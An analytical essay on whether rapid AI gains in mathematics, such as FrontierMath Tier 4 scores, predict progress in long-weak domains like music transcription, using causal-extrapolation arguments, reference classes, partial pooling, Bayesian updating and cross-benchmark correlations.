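# Does rapid AI progress on some tasks predict progress where AI has long been weak?

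## The forecasting question and the distinctions it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved at very different speeds in different kinds of work. In mathematics and programming, it went from school exercises to professional and research-level problems within a few years. In some other fields, including a few with decades of research behind them, it stayed far below skilled people. Forecasters see rapid progress in one task family (a group of tasks that call on similar skills and that researchers usually measure together, such as competition mathematics) and must predict what will happen in a weak domain, meaning one where AI has long scored far below skilled humans. Music transcription, the conversion of a recording into written notes, is a useful test case because AI was poor at it for decades and its accuracy changed measurably in 2026.

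One short answer is that progress in a domain where AI has long been weak will stay slow because it has always been slow. Another is that the domain will improve soon because AI is improving everywhere. Either may be right in a given case, but each depends on a premise that usually goes unstated. Comparison with a well-measured case of rapid progress makes these premises easier to see.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

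A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. Mathematics professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the 50 original Tier 4 problems. They typically spent some weeks on a small piece of research, then turned the result into a question whose answer a program can check.

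When FrontierMath Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a prediction-market page that opened on the day of the announcement, gives a more exact figure of 6.25% for OpenAI's o4-mini, or three of the 48 problems that Epoch AI kept private. Wolf (2025) reported in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* that most leading models scored zero. Epoch AI warned on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some of them for decades.

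The scores then climbed quickly. In a test that Epoch AI ran for its *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems, or 13%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 38% for a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced the model of that name, with a score of 97.6%. Within days, as 量子位 reported, GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

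The first and last of these figures come from different problem sets. The original set, documented in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, contained many errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7, leaving 43, of which 41 are private. Some of the rise, though probably a small part, comes from these changes, because a model may answer a faulty problem correctly and get no credit. Thirty-one problems needed no change, and even if all three of o4-mini's successes were among them, it would have scored only about 10% on those 31.

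The test conditions also changed in November 2025, when Epoch AI increased tenfold the amount of text a model may read and write while working on a problem, which helped later models. OpenAI itself ran the test that produced the 97.6%. It also funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 original private problems, so its models may have had an advantage. There is little evidence that they did. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the problems that Epoch AI had withheld from OpenAI and 25% of the others, the opposite of what leaked answers would produce. A competitor's model had also already come close to the top. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Epoch AI measured Anthropic's model at 88% on the corrected set in June 2026. There is therefore little doubt that scores rose, though the exact size of the rise is debatable.

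However, a full score on a benchmark does not mean that AI can solve every problem in the field. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI systems 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 for each, and required a formal proof or disproof that a computer could check. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of them (3%).

### How models acquire an ability

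Today's language models learn in stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, and so picks up broad knowledge that isn't aimed at any particular task. In fine-tuning, the model trains further on a smaller set of examples that developers select for a particular job or style of behaviour. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts many problems, a program checks each answer, and training makes whatever led to correct answers more likely. The program can be a proof checker or a set of software tests.

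Mathematics suits the last of these stages unusually well because its answers are right or wrong. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* links the field's rapid progress to this property. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI celebrated a system that scored 55% on a test of school arithmetic on which children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. Mint adds that, not long ago, people expected mathematics to be among the last fields that AI would transform, so a field that now prompts optimism about slow domains was once considered one itself.

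### What the two short answers assume

People who expect slow progress in a domain because progress there has always been slow are extrapolating from the record. The economist Robin Hanson made such a forecast in 2012. He asked AI experts how far they had come towards human-level ability over the previous 20 years, extended their answers forward, and estimated that reaching it would take a century or longer. Extrapolating this way means assuming that the domain's bottleneck, whatever has held it back, will persist. If the bottleneck was a missing method and that method now exists, the record comes from conditions that no longer hold. Even so, decades of failure by capable people are good evidence that there was a real obstacle, so anyone who sets the record aside should be able to name what has changed.

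*What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) uses Hanson's forecast as one of its examples against extrapolation. For tasks that AI already performs with at least minimal competence, Erdil thinks extrapolation is often a more reliable guide to the rate of progress than estimating how hard the task is. For tasks that AI cannot do, or does very badly, he would instead estimate difficulty from such things as the supply of training data, the cost of a reward signal and the computing power of the human brain. Either method could therefore apply to a domain where AI is weak, depending on how weak it is. Erdil picked his historical examples because the forecasts went wrong, so they show that extrapolation can fail badly but not how often it does.

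A forecaster who knows only that AI is improving in a domain cannot tell whether to expect a large change or a negligible one. The claim that "AI is improving everywhere" nonetheless assumes that general improvement reaches every domain about as fast as it reaches the famous ones. In OpenAI's published results for its own models, the score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose by 14.6 points between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, from 83.0% to 97.6%, while the score on LifeSciBench, a life-science benchmark, rose by only 0.4 points, to 60.3%. The comparison is rough because points on the two benchmarks are not a common unit.

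AI progress differs even between mathematics and programming. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, compares models on indices that combine many benchmarks into one scale. GPT-6 Astra holds the record in mathematics, at 170, but its software engineering score of 164 is behind the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The question also depends on what "everywhere" covers. Erdil noted in 2025 that remote office work and robotics had no high-quality benchmarks. Without measurements, no one can say with much confidence that performance in an area is improving.

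### Three meanings of "weak"

People call a domain weak for at least three reasons, and the reasons support different forecasts. The simplest is that AI's current level of performance is low. Tier 4 was weak in this sense in July 2025, but it had no measured growth rate yet because the benchmark was only a few days old.

A low level of performance is poor evidence of slow growth, which is a separate property. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 still scored below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026, only months before Claude Fable 5 scored 88%. Growth is also hard to measure near the bottom of a scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) rates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty with a single number, and relates the score to the gap between them by an S-shaped curve. The curve is flat where capability is far below difficulty, so a bad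 model and a much worse one both score about zero. Scores rise noticeably only in the middle of the curve and flatten again near 100%. Systems can therefore improve steadily at a task for years while their scores barely change. Ho and colleagues concede that a single number oversimplifies capability, but the flat stretch at the bottom does not depend on that simplification, because a test that every system fails cannot show which systems are better.

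The remaining possibility is that few people have made a serious attempt. A field can have a poor record because nobody brought strong methods, adequate data and money to it at the same time, and such a record is only slight evidence that the task is hard. Forty years of well-funded failure would be stronger evidence. Both histories can produce the same chart of scores, so the forecaster has to find out who tried and what methods, data and money they had. The term "weak domain" describes only the current level of performance, so claims about how fast it is improving or how much effort it has received need separate evidence.

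### Model transfer and method transfer

Progress in mathematics could spread to a domain where AI is weak by two routes. In model transfer, training a model on task A also makes that model better at task B. For example, a model trained on proofs might then make fewer mistakes in chemistry, even though no chemistry was added to its training. In method transfer, people take a technique that worked on task A and apply it to task B, using data and training specific to B. For example, a team might build a music transcription system by reinforcement learning, with a program that compares the system's notes against a correct list, without using a model trained on mathematics.

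The routes require different things from a domain. Model transfer requires nothing from the people who work in it, because the next general model is already better at their task. Method transfer requires a team that decides to do the work, suitable data, and some way to tell good outputs from bad ones. Evidence about one route may also not apply to the other. If an experiment trains a model on mathematics, tests it on music and finds no gain, that counts against model transfer between the two, but it doesn't show whether training a model on music with the same technique would work.

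The two are easy to confuse from outside, because companies train one general model on many kinds of task at once. When a new release is better at both mathematics and office work, the first improvement did not necessarily cause the second. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra's gains in professional work partly to targeted training for professional environments. That is closer to method transfer, even though it took place inside a single model.

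### Which rate, and on what condition

Suppose AI scores 20% in a hypothetical domain and gains 2 points a year. At that rate, it will take 30 years to reach 80%. At 15 points a year, it will take 4. Two forecasters who agree on the current score and the target can therefore differ by 26 years if one uses the domain's own past rate and the other uses the rate from a family of tasks where AI is improving faster.

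An S-shaped curve shortens both forecasts by about a quarter, whereas the choice of rate changes them more than sevenfold. Suppose the score *p* follows the logistic curve, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), where *x* is capability minus difficulty and grows by the same amount every year. The score then rises each year by roughly *p*(1 − *p*) times the growth in *x*. If the score is 20% and rising by 2 points a year, *x* grows by 0.02/0.16, or 0.125, a year. To take the score from 20% to 80%, *x* has to rise by 2.77, which takes about 22 years instead of 30. The same calculation for the fast rate gives 3 years instead of 4. The curve is also nearly flat at the bottom. At a score of 2%, the slow domain's steady growth in *x* would raise the score by only a quarter of a point a year, which is easy to mistake for no progress.

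Whether the fast rate ever applies may depend on a decision that no one has yet made. A conditional forecast describes what would happen if someone seriously applied the technique, while an unconditional forecast describes what will happen by a given date, so it has to include the chance that someone applies the technique in time. If the invented domain has a deadline of ten years, it will be at only 40% by then at 2 points a year. It can reach 80% only at the fast rate, and since that climb takes up to four years, the work has to start within about six. Suppose two forecasters both think a serious attempt has a 70% chance of producing the fast rate. One thinks there is a 30% chance that a team starts in time, which gives an unconditional forecast of 0.3 × 0.7, or 21%. The other puts that chance at 90% and arrives at 63%. The two agree about AI but disagree about funding, data and whether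 anyone will take an interest.

The distinction also matters when the forecasts are judged after ten years. If the domain is still at 40%, that counts against the 63% forecast whatever the reason, but against the shared conditional forecast only if a serious team made the attempt. With model transfer, the two kinds of forecast are similar, because general training can improve a domain as a by-product, without anyone choosing to work on it.

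## The argument for carry-over and the conditions it depends on

People who expect progress to carry over from one field to another are making a causal argument. Something produced the gains in mathematics, and they expect it to produce gains elsewhere too. If A is the field that improved quickly, B is the weak domain and C is the cause, the argument has four premises:

1. C produced the gains in A.
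2. People can apply C to B.
3. B was weak because it lacked C.
4. Someone will apply C to B.

Moderate doubts about each premise add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Suppose a forecaster gives the premises probabilities of 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6, judging each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The probability that all four are true is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 17%. The chance that B will improve is higher than that, because B may also improve for reasons unrelated to A.

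### What caused the gains in A

Rapid progress usually has several causes. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, tracks progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes successfully 50% of the time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that better algorithms produced 46% of the growth in time horizons and additional computing power the rest. The gains from these causes may not spread equally across tasks. Extra computing power in pre-training can improve a model at many tasks, while an algorithm may depend on a feature that only some tasks have, such as an answer that a program can check.

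*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) proposes instead that the cause of progress changed over time. On its hypothesis, language models first improved because developers trained larger models on more data. Those gains levelled off, but overall performance kept rising because developers added reasoning, training models to work through a problem in steps before answering. If so, the recent gains should carry over mainly to tasks where working in steps helps. The evidence is indirect, since the paper shows only that such a process could have produced the observed curve.

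A forecaster can make this argument without knowing exactly what C is, as long as they can identify one component that produced a large share of the gains and that B could use. Researchers can look for such a component by adding a candidate to a model while keeping everything else the same. The argument fails if the gains came from something that only A has, such as a large stock of practice problems that experts had already written.

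### Whether the same cause would work in B

Economists have a similar problem when they use an experiment in one population to predict a policy's effect in another. *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) describes three levels at which the populations can differ. First, they may have different amounts of something that strengthens the effect. If smaller classes help pupils more when teachers are good, for example, a district with worse teachers will benefit less. Second, the same factor may work differently in each population. Extra lessons might help pupils review material in one school but harm their confidence in another, where classmates look down on those who attend. Third, the causal pathway may be missing altogether in one of the populations.

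All three can affect reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A weak domain may have fewer problems for a model to practise on, or the model may learn less from each problem. If no program can check the answers, this kind of training cannot be used, and adding more problems will not help.

People can sometimes change the domain to suit the technique. *Against external validity* (Reiss 2018) gives the example of the US government's radio spectrum auctions. The rules were too complex for theorists to predict what bidders would do, so experimenters tried different rules in the laboratory, and the real auctions used the ones that worked best. Developers can similarly write a scoring program for a weak domain, or restate its tasks so that a program can check the answers. FrontierMath's Tier 4, for example, contains pieces of research restated in this way. Reiss warns that this approach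 works only if people can create conditions close to those in the experiment, and that the remaining differences may matter. In AI, one such difference is that the checkable version of a task may leave out the part that made it hard.

### Whether B was weak because it lacked C

This premise faces an objection that philosophers call the extrapolator's circle. To establish that B lacked C and would improve with it, a forecaster has to know a lot about B, perhaps enough to forecast B without looking at A. In Khosrowi's version, researchers know that X affects Y through Z in one population. They can confirm that the same mechanism exists in a second population by showing that X affects Z and Z affects Y there. But this already shows that X affects Y in the second population, so the original experiment adds nothing.

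The philosopher Daniel Steel proposed a solution called comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the mechanism in the system they can study, then compare it with the target only at the stages where a difference would matter. They look for distinctive marks that should be present if the mechanism is operating and preferably absent otherwise. Steel's example is whether aflatoxin, a mould toxin that causes cancer in several animal species, also does so in people. Khosrowi thinks the method works less well for predictions. He argues that when nobody has yet made the intervention in the target, economists cannot tell from the quantitative records they prefer whether the two systems are similar enough. He suggests they may also need qualitative evidence. For a domain where AI is weak, this might include engineers' accounts of where their systems fail.

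Reiss would start with a hypothesis about the target, B, and then ask what evidence would establish it. This makes the circle less of a problem, because most of the evidence about B is supposed to come from B itself. Progress in mathematics is still some evidence, since it shows that a technique exists and has worked somewhere, but it cannot show why AI has been weak at music transcription.

### Whether anyone will apply it

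A technique can go unused in a particular domain for a long time. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the airspeed record as an example of progress that stopped partly for lack of incentives. Aircraft designers improved propellers and then turbojets, replacing each technology when it reached its limit. Ramjets, the last of these, reached theirs at about 3,500 km/h, and the record still stands because there was not enough economic or regulatory will to develop anything better.

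A forecaster who relies on method transfer needs to know who would pay for the work and what they would gain. Model transfer does not depend on such incentives, but relying on it requires evidence that it extends to the domain being forecast.

### Bottlenecks and the traces they leave

A new technique removes some kinds of bottleneck and has no effect on others. Each kind tends to leave different evidence in a domain's history.

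If a domain was held back by the lack of a good method, its scores will usually have risen in steps, jumping when someone introduced a new approach and leveling off when that approach reached its limit. The airspeed record rose in roughly this way. During a plateau, extra data and money bring little improvement, and teams with very different resources get similar scores. Erdil makes a related argument about AI as a whole. He estimates that on most tasks developers can already match the brain's computing power and the amount of data a person sees in a lifetime, so he attributes the remaining gap to inferior algorithms. When the bottleneck is a missing method, a new technique can remove it completely, so the domain's past rate of improvement is a poor guide to its future rate.

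A shortage of data causes uneven progress within a domain. Systems do well where examples are plentiful and badly on neighbouring tasks that are no harder for people. Scores jump when someone releases a new dataset, even if the method stays the same. Music transcription is a plausible case because it lacked real recordings paired with time-aligned lists of their notes. When data is scarce, a new technique helps only if it can learn from fewer examples or supply the missing ones. Astral Codex Ten notes that AI researchers keep finding new ways to generate data, but that nobody knows how long they can continue.

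Some domains have plenty of examples to imitate but no easy way to tell whether a new attempt is any good. In these domains, systems tend to approach the quality of their examples and then stall, while sub-tasks with automatic checks improve faster than those that need an expert's judgement. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards cannot supply the missing feedback, because it requires an automatic check. A new way of checking would help, such as an accurate simulator or a second model that grades answers reliably.

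The signs that a task has received little effort are mostly found outside the scores. They include few papers, small budgets, no shared benchmark, and best published results that come from models several generations old. On such a task, the first well-funded attempt may produce a large gain with a technique that is already common elsewhere. A new technique may make an attempt cheaper, but people still have to do the work of applying it to the task.

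The standard of success may also be unclear. If experts disagree about what counts as a good result, scores tend to level off at about the rate at which the experts agree with one another, and the ranking of systems depends on the measure used. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne predicted that computers would do well at tasks with measurable criteria for success, because programmers could write rules for them. Erdil points out that deep learning undermined this reasoning, because its systems perform many tasks without hand-written rules. He thinks clear criteria may still matter because they make reinforcement learning easier. No training technique can determine what people want from a task, so this bottleneck lasts until people agree on a standard.

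These traces can mislead. A new dataset may attract more researchers to a field, so a jump after its release could come from the extra effort instead of the data. A domain may also have more than one bottleneck. Suppose the existing method limits scores in a domain to 25%, while the available data would limit even a perfect method to 40%. The domain's history will show signs of only the method bottleneck, because systems have never come near the data limit. A new method will then raise the score quickly to 40%, where it will stop.

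The following questions help to judge whether a domain's history still predicts its future:

- What was the bottleneck, and what evidence from the domain itself points to it?
- Has anything removed or weakened that bottleneck, and when?
- Who has tried the new technique there, and with what data and money?
- How much of the record dates from after that attempt?
- If the old bottleneck disappeared, what would limit progress next?
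- Would the usual measure register an improvement if there were one?

If nothing has changed, or if a capable team has already tried the technique and failed, the old growth rate remains the better guide.

### Forecasting from the difficulty of the task

For tasks that AI can barely do, Erdil proposes estimating how hard the task is instead of extrapolating. He argues partly from the mistakes of past forecasters, who took the AI methods of their own time for permanent features of AI. Between 2012 and 2019, the dominant systems learned from labelled examples and were good at prediction, and some economists came to think of AI as "prediction machines". Systems that generate text and images then made that description obsolete. Erdil also reproduces a table of what AI could and could not do, from a 2016 article by the AI researcher Andrew Ng. The table does not mention question answering, reading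 comprehension, image generation, programming or mathematics.

Erdil makes the same criticism of the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. In Erdil's reconstruction, language models could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, and automation would be worth its cost for 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. Automation would cut the cost of each by about 15%, equivalent to a productivity gain of 1/0.85 − 1, or 17.6%. The overall gain is then 4.6% × 17.6%, or about 0.8%. Erdil accepts this as a reasonable estimate for a better version of existing language models, but he objects that the calculation holds the set of tasks fixed, whereas he expects AI to become capable of many tasks it cannot yet do.

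Erdil starts from the fact that the human brain can do such tasks. He infers that about 10^15 operations a second should be enough to run an equivalent system and 10^24 operations enough to train it, with as much data as a person sees in a lifetime. Based on the size of the human genome, he estimates that the learning algorithm should need far less than 100 megabytes. For most tasks, only the algorithm is still missing. Erdil assumes that the computation needed to find it lies between what developers have already used, probably 10^26 to 10^30 operations, and 10^45, a physical upper limit on what evolution could have used. He treats every tenfold step in that range as equally likely. If developers' total computation grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of the 15 steps above 10^30, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm. He halves this to allow for errors in the model,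 but then argues that the true probability of human-level AI by 2030 is significantly higher than 10%, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

The 20% depends heavily on treating every step as equally likely, an assumption made for lack of better information. It also concerns human-level AI in general, not any particular weak domain. To predict which tasks will come first, Erdil looks for those where AI has the greatest advantage in data and the smallest disadvantage in algorithms. He expects scientific reasoning to be relatively easy for AI because people's own algorithms for it are probably inefficient, unlike those for perception and movement. An earlier study of language models and jobs had treated scientific skills as a sign that a task would be hard to automate. The later rise in FrontierMath scores fits Erdil's view, but it could also have happened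 because programs can check answers in mathematics. By Erdil's reasoning, music transcription should be one of the harder cases because it depends on hearing.

Medical researchers have long debated forecasts of this kind, which infer an effect from how something works. Howick and Aronson list four problems with extrapolating from knowledge of mechanisms: the knowledge is often incomplete, it may not apply outside the laboratory, mechanisms can behave paradoxically, and the extrapolator's circle arises here too. They still recommend using such knowledge once researchers have dealt with these problems, because it can reduce uncertainty, though not remove it.

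### The case for extrapolating trends

Trend extrapolation has a better record than Erdil's examples suggest, at least when the trend is well established. Astral Codex Ten collects cases where forecasters wrongly predicted that a trend was about to flatten. The United Nations kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters kept predicting the same for the growth of solar power.

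Astral Codex Ten's leading example is an S-shaped curve that a Wharton team fitted to METR's time horizons in early 2026. The curve in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* is steepest on 6 June 2025, which would mean growth had already begun to slow. The next model released after the analysis did better than the curve predicted. That result counts against the predicted plateau, but one model is too little evidence to reject the paper's account of what caused the gains. Astral Codex Ten and Erdil both chose their examples because the forecasts failed, so neither collection shows how often each method works.

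For processes that nobody understands well, Astral Codex Ten recommends defaulting to Lindy's law, the expectation that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. Under one simple version of the law, the chance that a trend of age *T* ends within the next *t* years is *t*/(*T* + *t*). If rapid AI progress began in 2019, it had lasted seven years by 2026, so the chance that it ends within the next two years is 2/9, or 22%. Astral Codex Ten argues that anyone who expects it to end sooner should explain why with a model of what drives AI progress.

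The same default can support pessimism about a weak domain. If progress there has been slow for 40 years, Lindy's law gives a 5/45, or 11%, chance that the slow period will end within five years. The AI trend and the domain's own trend are both real, but they lead to opposite forecasts. Lindy's law is meant for processes that nobody understands, so a forecaster with good evidence about the bottleneck should give it less weight.

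Even a correct extrapolation may not answer the question. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?* says that a line which has been straight for many years will often continue for another year or two, but it is hard to know which real-world abilities will arrive when the line reaches a given height. For example, someone could correctly forecast that time horizons will double and still not know whether a model will be able to transcribe a string quartet.

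### Which past cases count as similar

A forecaster who uses past cases has to decide which ones are similar enough to count. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021), a chapter of a forecasting textbook, gives three estimates of how likely Joe Biden was, as of November 2021, to be US president three years later. Of 58 presidential terms, 49 had run their full length, which suggests 84%. Excluding terms that ended before the point Biden had already reached raises the figure to 92%. Death rates for someone of his age give 85%.

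Those three answers are close together, but others can differ greatly. The chapter also describes an article that gave Donald Trump a 3% chance of winning the 2016 election. Its author classed him with candidates who attract media attention but "could never be president", none of whom had ever won. The chapter recommends using the simplest classes available, or averaging over several so that no single choice dominates.

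Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The probability of an event can change with how we classify it, and often no classification is clearly right. Philosophers usually treat this as an objection to frequentism, the view that a probability is a frequency within some class of cases. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of the other main interpretations of probability also have the problem, including subjectivism, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief. Forecasters therefore cannot avoid it by calling their estimate a personal judgement, because they still have to decide which evidence should shape that judgement.

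Music transcription can be classed as a perception task, a task with fairly checkable answers, or a problem that resisted researchers for decades. Suppose large gains followed a new technique within five years in 60% of past cases with checkable answers, but in only 10% of problems that had resisted for decades. Averaging these invented figures gives 35%, which is a reasonable starting point if nothing else is known. A narrower class would fit better, but it would contain fewer cases, and the narrowest contains only music transcription. The argument from causes is a reason to choose cases by their bottleneck, so a domain that lacked data should be compared with others that lacked data, even if they don't involve sound.

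The choice of what to count also matters when the event has never happened. The rule of thumb in *Base Rates and Reference Classes* is that after *n* opportunities without a success, the chance of success at the next one is 1/(*n* + 2). If a domain has gone 40 years without a breakthrough and each year counts as an opportunity, the chance of one next year is 1/42, or about 2%. If we instead count serious attempts, and there have been only three, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/5, or 20%.

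### Partial pooling

Forecasters can combine a domain's own record with the average of other domains by using partial pooling, a statistical method that weights each according to how informative it is. The textbook chapter *Multilevel linear models* explains the method with measurements of radon, a radioactive gas, in houses in Minnesota's 85 counties. Lac Qui Parle County had the highest average, but it came from only two measurements and probably overstated the county's radon level. Using the state average instead would ignore real differences between counties.

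The method's estimate for a group is approximately

(*n*/σ² × own average + 1/τ² × overall average) ÷ (*n*/σ² + 1/τ²),

where *n* is the number of observations in the group, σ is the standard deviation of observations within a group, and τ is the standard deviation of the true averages across groups. The estimate moves towards the overall average when the group has few observations, when those observations are noisy, or when groups differ little from one another. In the radon data, what the other counties revealed about a given county was worth about five measurements there.

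In *Multilevel (hierarchical) modeling*, Gelman (2004) tested the method on these data by removing one measurement at a time and predicting it from the rest. The typical error was 0.84 when he treated all counties as identical, 0.86 when he treated each separately, and 0.79 with partial pooling. The improvement is modest, but it shows that treating counties as either identical or unrelated loses information.

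The same formula works for growth rates. Suppose a weak domain has gained an average of 2 points a year, other domains average 10, and yearly noise has a standard deviation of 5. If true growth rates also vary across domains with a standard deviation of 5, the average of the other domains counts as much as one year of the weak domain's own data. After two years of data, the estimate is (2 × 2 + 1 × 10)/3, or 4.7 points a year. After 20 years, it is 2.4. If the standard deviation across domains is only 2.5, the average of the other domains counts as much as four years of data, and the estimates rise to 7.3 after two years and 3.3 after 20.

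A long record therefore outweighs the average of other domains, but only if it measures the rate the forecaster wants to know. Twenty years of results with old methods are 20 observations of growth without the new technique. If no one has used the technique in the domain, there are no observations of growth with it, so the formula gives the average of the domains where people have used it. That average may be too high, because people tend to try a technique first where they expect it to work.

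The overall average can also be adjusted for relevant differences. Gelman pulled each county's estimate towards the radon level typical of counties with similar amounts of uranium in the soil, since uranium is a source of radon. When he left out whole counties and predicted their levels, the typical error was 0.40, compared with 0.50 for a model that treated all counties as identical. A forecaster could similarly pull an estimate of AI progress in one domain towards the rate typical of domains with similar data and feedback. However, such patterns do not establish causes. In Gelman's data, counties with a higher share of basements had lower radon levels after he adjusted for other factors, although individual houses with basements had higher levels. He suggests that the share may stand in for something else, such as soil type.

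### How much a year of slow progress should count

A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to update a belief about the bottleneck when new results arrive. In an invented example, the forecaster starts with two hypotheses about a domain, M with a probability of 0.3 and D with a probability of 0.7. Under M, the bottleneck was method, and the domain will gain 15 points a year once someone applies a new technique. Under D, the bottleneck was data, and the domain will gain 2 points a year with or without the technique. Yearly noise has a standard deviation of 5 points, and in the first year the domain gains 3.

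Suppose first that a team certainly applied the technique. With normally distributed noise, the likelihood of a result is proportional to e^(−*d*²/(2 × 5²)), where *d* is the distance between the result and the prediction. Under M, the result is 12 points below the prediction, so the likelihood is e^(−144/50), or 0.056. Under D, it is 1 point above, which gives e^(−1/50), or 0.980. The new probability of M is

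(0.3 × 0.056) ÷ (0.3 × 0.056 + 0.7 × 0.980) ≈ 0.02.

One disappointing year has almost eliminated M.

Now suppose that there was only a 20% chance that anyone applied the technique. If nobody did, M also predicts a gain of 2 points. The likelihood under M becomes 0.2 × 0.056 + 0.8 × 0.980, or 0.795, while under D it remains 0.980. The new probability of M is

(0.3 × 0.795) ÷ (0.3 × 0.795 + 0.7 × 0.980) ≈ 0.26.

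The same disappointing year barely changes the forecast here. If a team definitely applies the technique in the second year, the expected gain is 0.26 × 15 + 0.74 × 2, or about 5.4 points. In the first scenario, where the technique had already failed, the expected gain is only 2.3 points.

A large gain would be informative in both scenarios, because it would suggest both that M is true and that someone applied the technique:

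| Gain in the first year | Probability of M if a team certainly applied the technique | Probability of M if there was a 20% chance that anyone did |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| 14 points | 0.88 | 0.65 |

More years of slow progress would make little difference if the 20% is the chance that anyone applied the technique at any time. Each slow year makes it less likely that M is true and someone applied the technique, but it is not evidence against the possibility that M is true and nobody did. Even endless slow years would only reduce the probability of M to 0.24/0.94, or just under 0.26. Asking the teams in the field what they tried would be far more useful. If one of them had applied the technique, the probability would fall to 0.02 or lower. If none had, the slow progress would not count against M, and the probability would return to 0.3.

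## Correlations between scores in different domains

The more closely domains are related, the more a forecaster should adjust the forecast for a weak domain towards the average across domains. Benchmark results can help measure how closely they are related. If models that do well in mathematics usually do well in programming and science too, they may have some common ability that would also help them in other domains.

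### Epoch AI's study of 15 benchmarks

Epoch AI sorted 15 benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and calculated a rank correlation for every pair of benchmarks. A rank correlation is 1 if the models rank in the same order on both benchmarks, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The median was 0.73 over all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

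One passage on the study's web page swaps the last two figures, which must be a slip. A newsletter post by Epoch AI repeats 0.79 within categories and 0.68 between them. The study concludes that correlations are "nearly as high" between categories as within them, which makes sense only if the figure within categories is higher.

The correlation for any single pair is less certain than the median over 105 pairs, because some pairs have only five models in common. Two unrelated rankings of five models will correlate at 0.7 or more about 12% of the time (14 of the 120 possible orders).

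### The Epoch Capabilities Index

High correlations are the reason Epoch AI gives for summarising each model in one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The current version, according to Epoch AI, combines 41 benchmarks. It uses the S-shaped curve of Ho and colleagues, with a separate slope for each benchmark. The predicted score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)),

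where C_m is capability, D_b is difficulty, α_b is how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is the logistic function. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If its capability is 0.5 higher and the slope is 2, it scores σ(1), or 73%.

Most models have scores on only some of the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible total, so they relied on benchmarks that models had in common. Suppose model P scores 90% on an easy test and 50% on a medium one, while model Q scores 80% on the medium test and 50% on a hard one. Q is more capable because it scored higher on the only test they share. The fitting procedure makes all such comparisons at once by choosing the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring predicted scores closest to actual ones.

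A single number for each model explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. It would have predicted scores badly if models' abilities were mostly separate. However, Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to these same scores, so the percentages measure how well it describes existing results, not how well it forecasts new ones.

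The residuals (actual minus predicted scores) show some specialisation. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Ho and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that the companies optimise their models for different things.

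### Principal components and "Claudiness"

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which data vary most. If models' mathematics and programming scores rise together, a chart of one score against the other shows points near a sloping line. A model's position along that line is enough to estimate both scores fairly well. The line is the first principal component. The second is at right angles to it and measures how far each model is from the line. With 40 benchmarks the chart has 40 dimensions, but the procedure is the same.

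The first component's share of the variation depends mainly on the average correlation. If *n* benchmarks all correlate with one another at *r*, and each counts equally, the share is

(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) ÷ *n*.

Five benchmarks that correlate at 0.71 give a share of 77%. A large share therefore mostly restates that the correlations are high and does not explain them. For the same correlation, smaller sets of benchmarks also give larger shares. When *r* is 0.5, the share is 75% for two benchmarks and 51% for 40.

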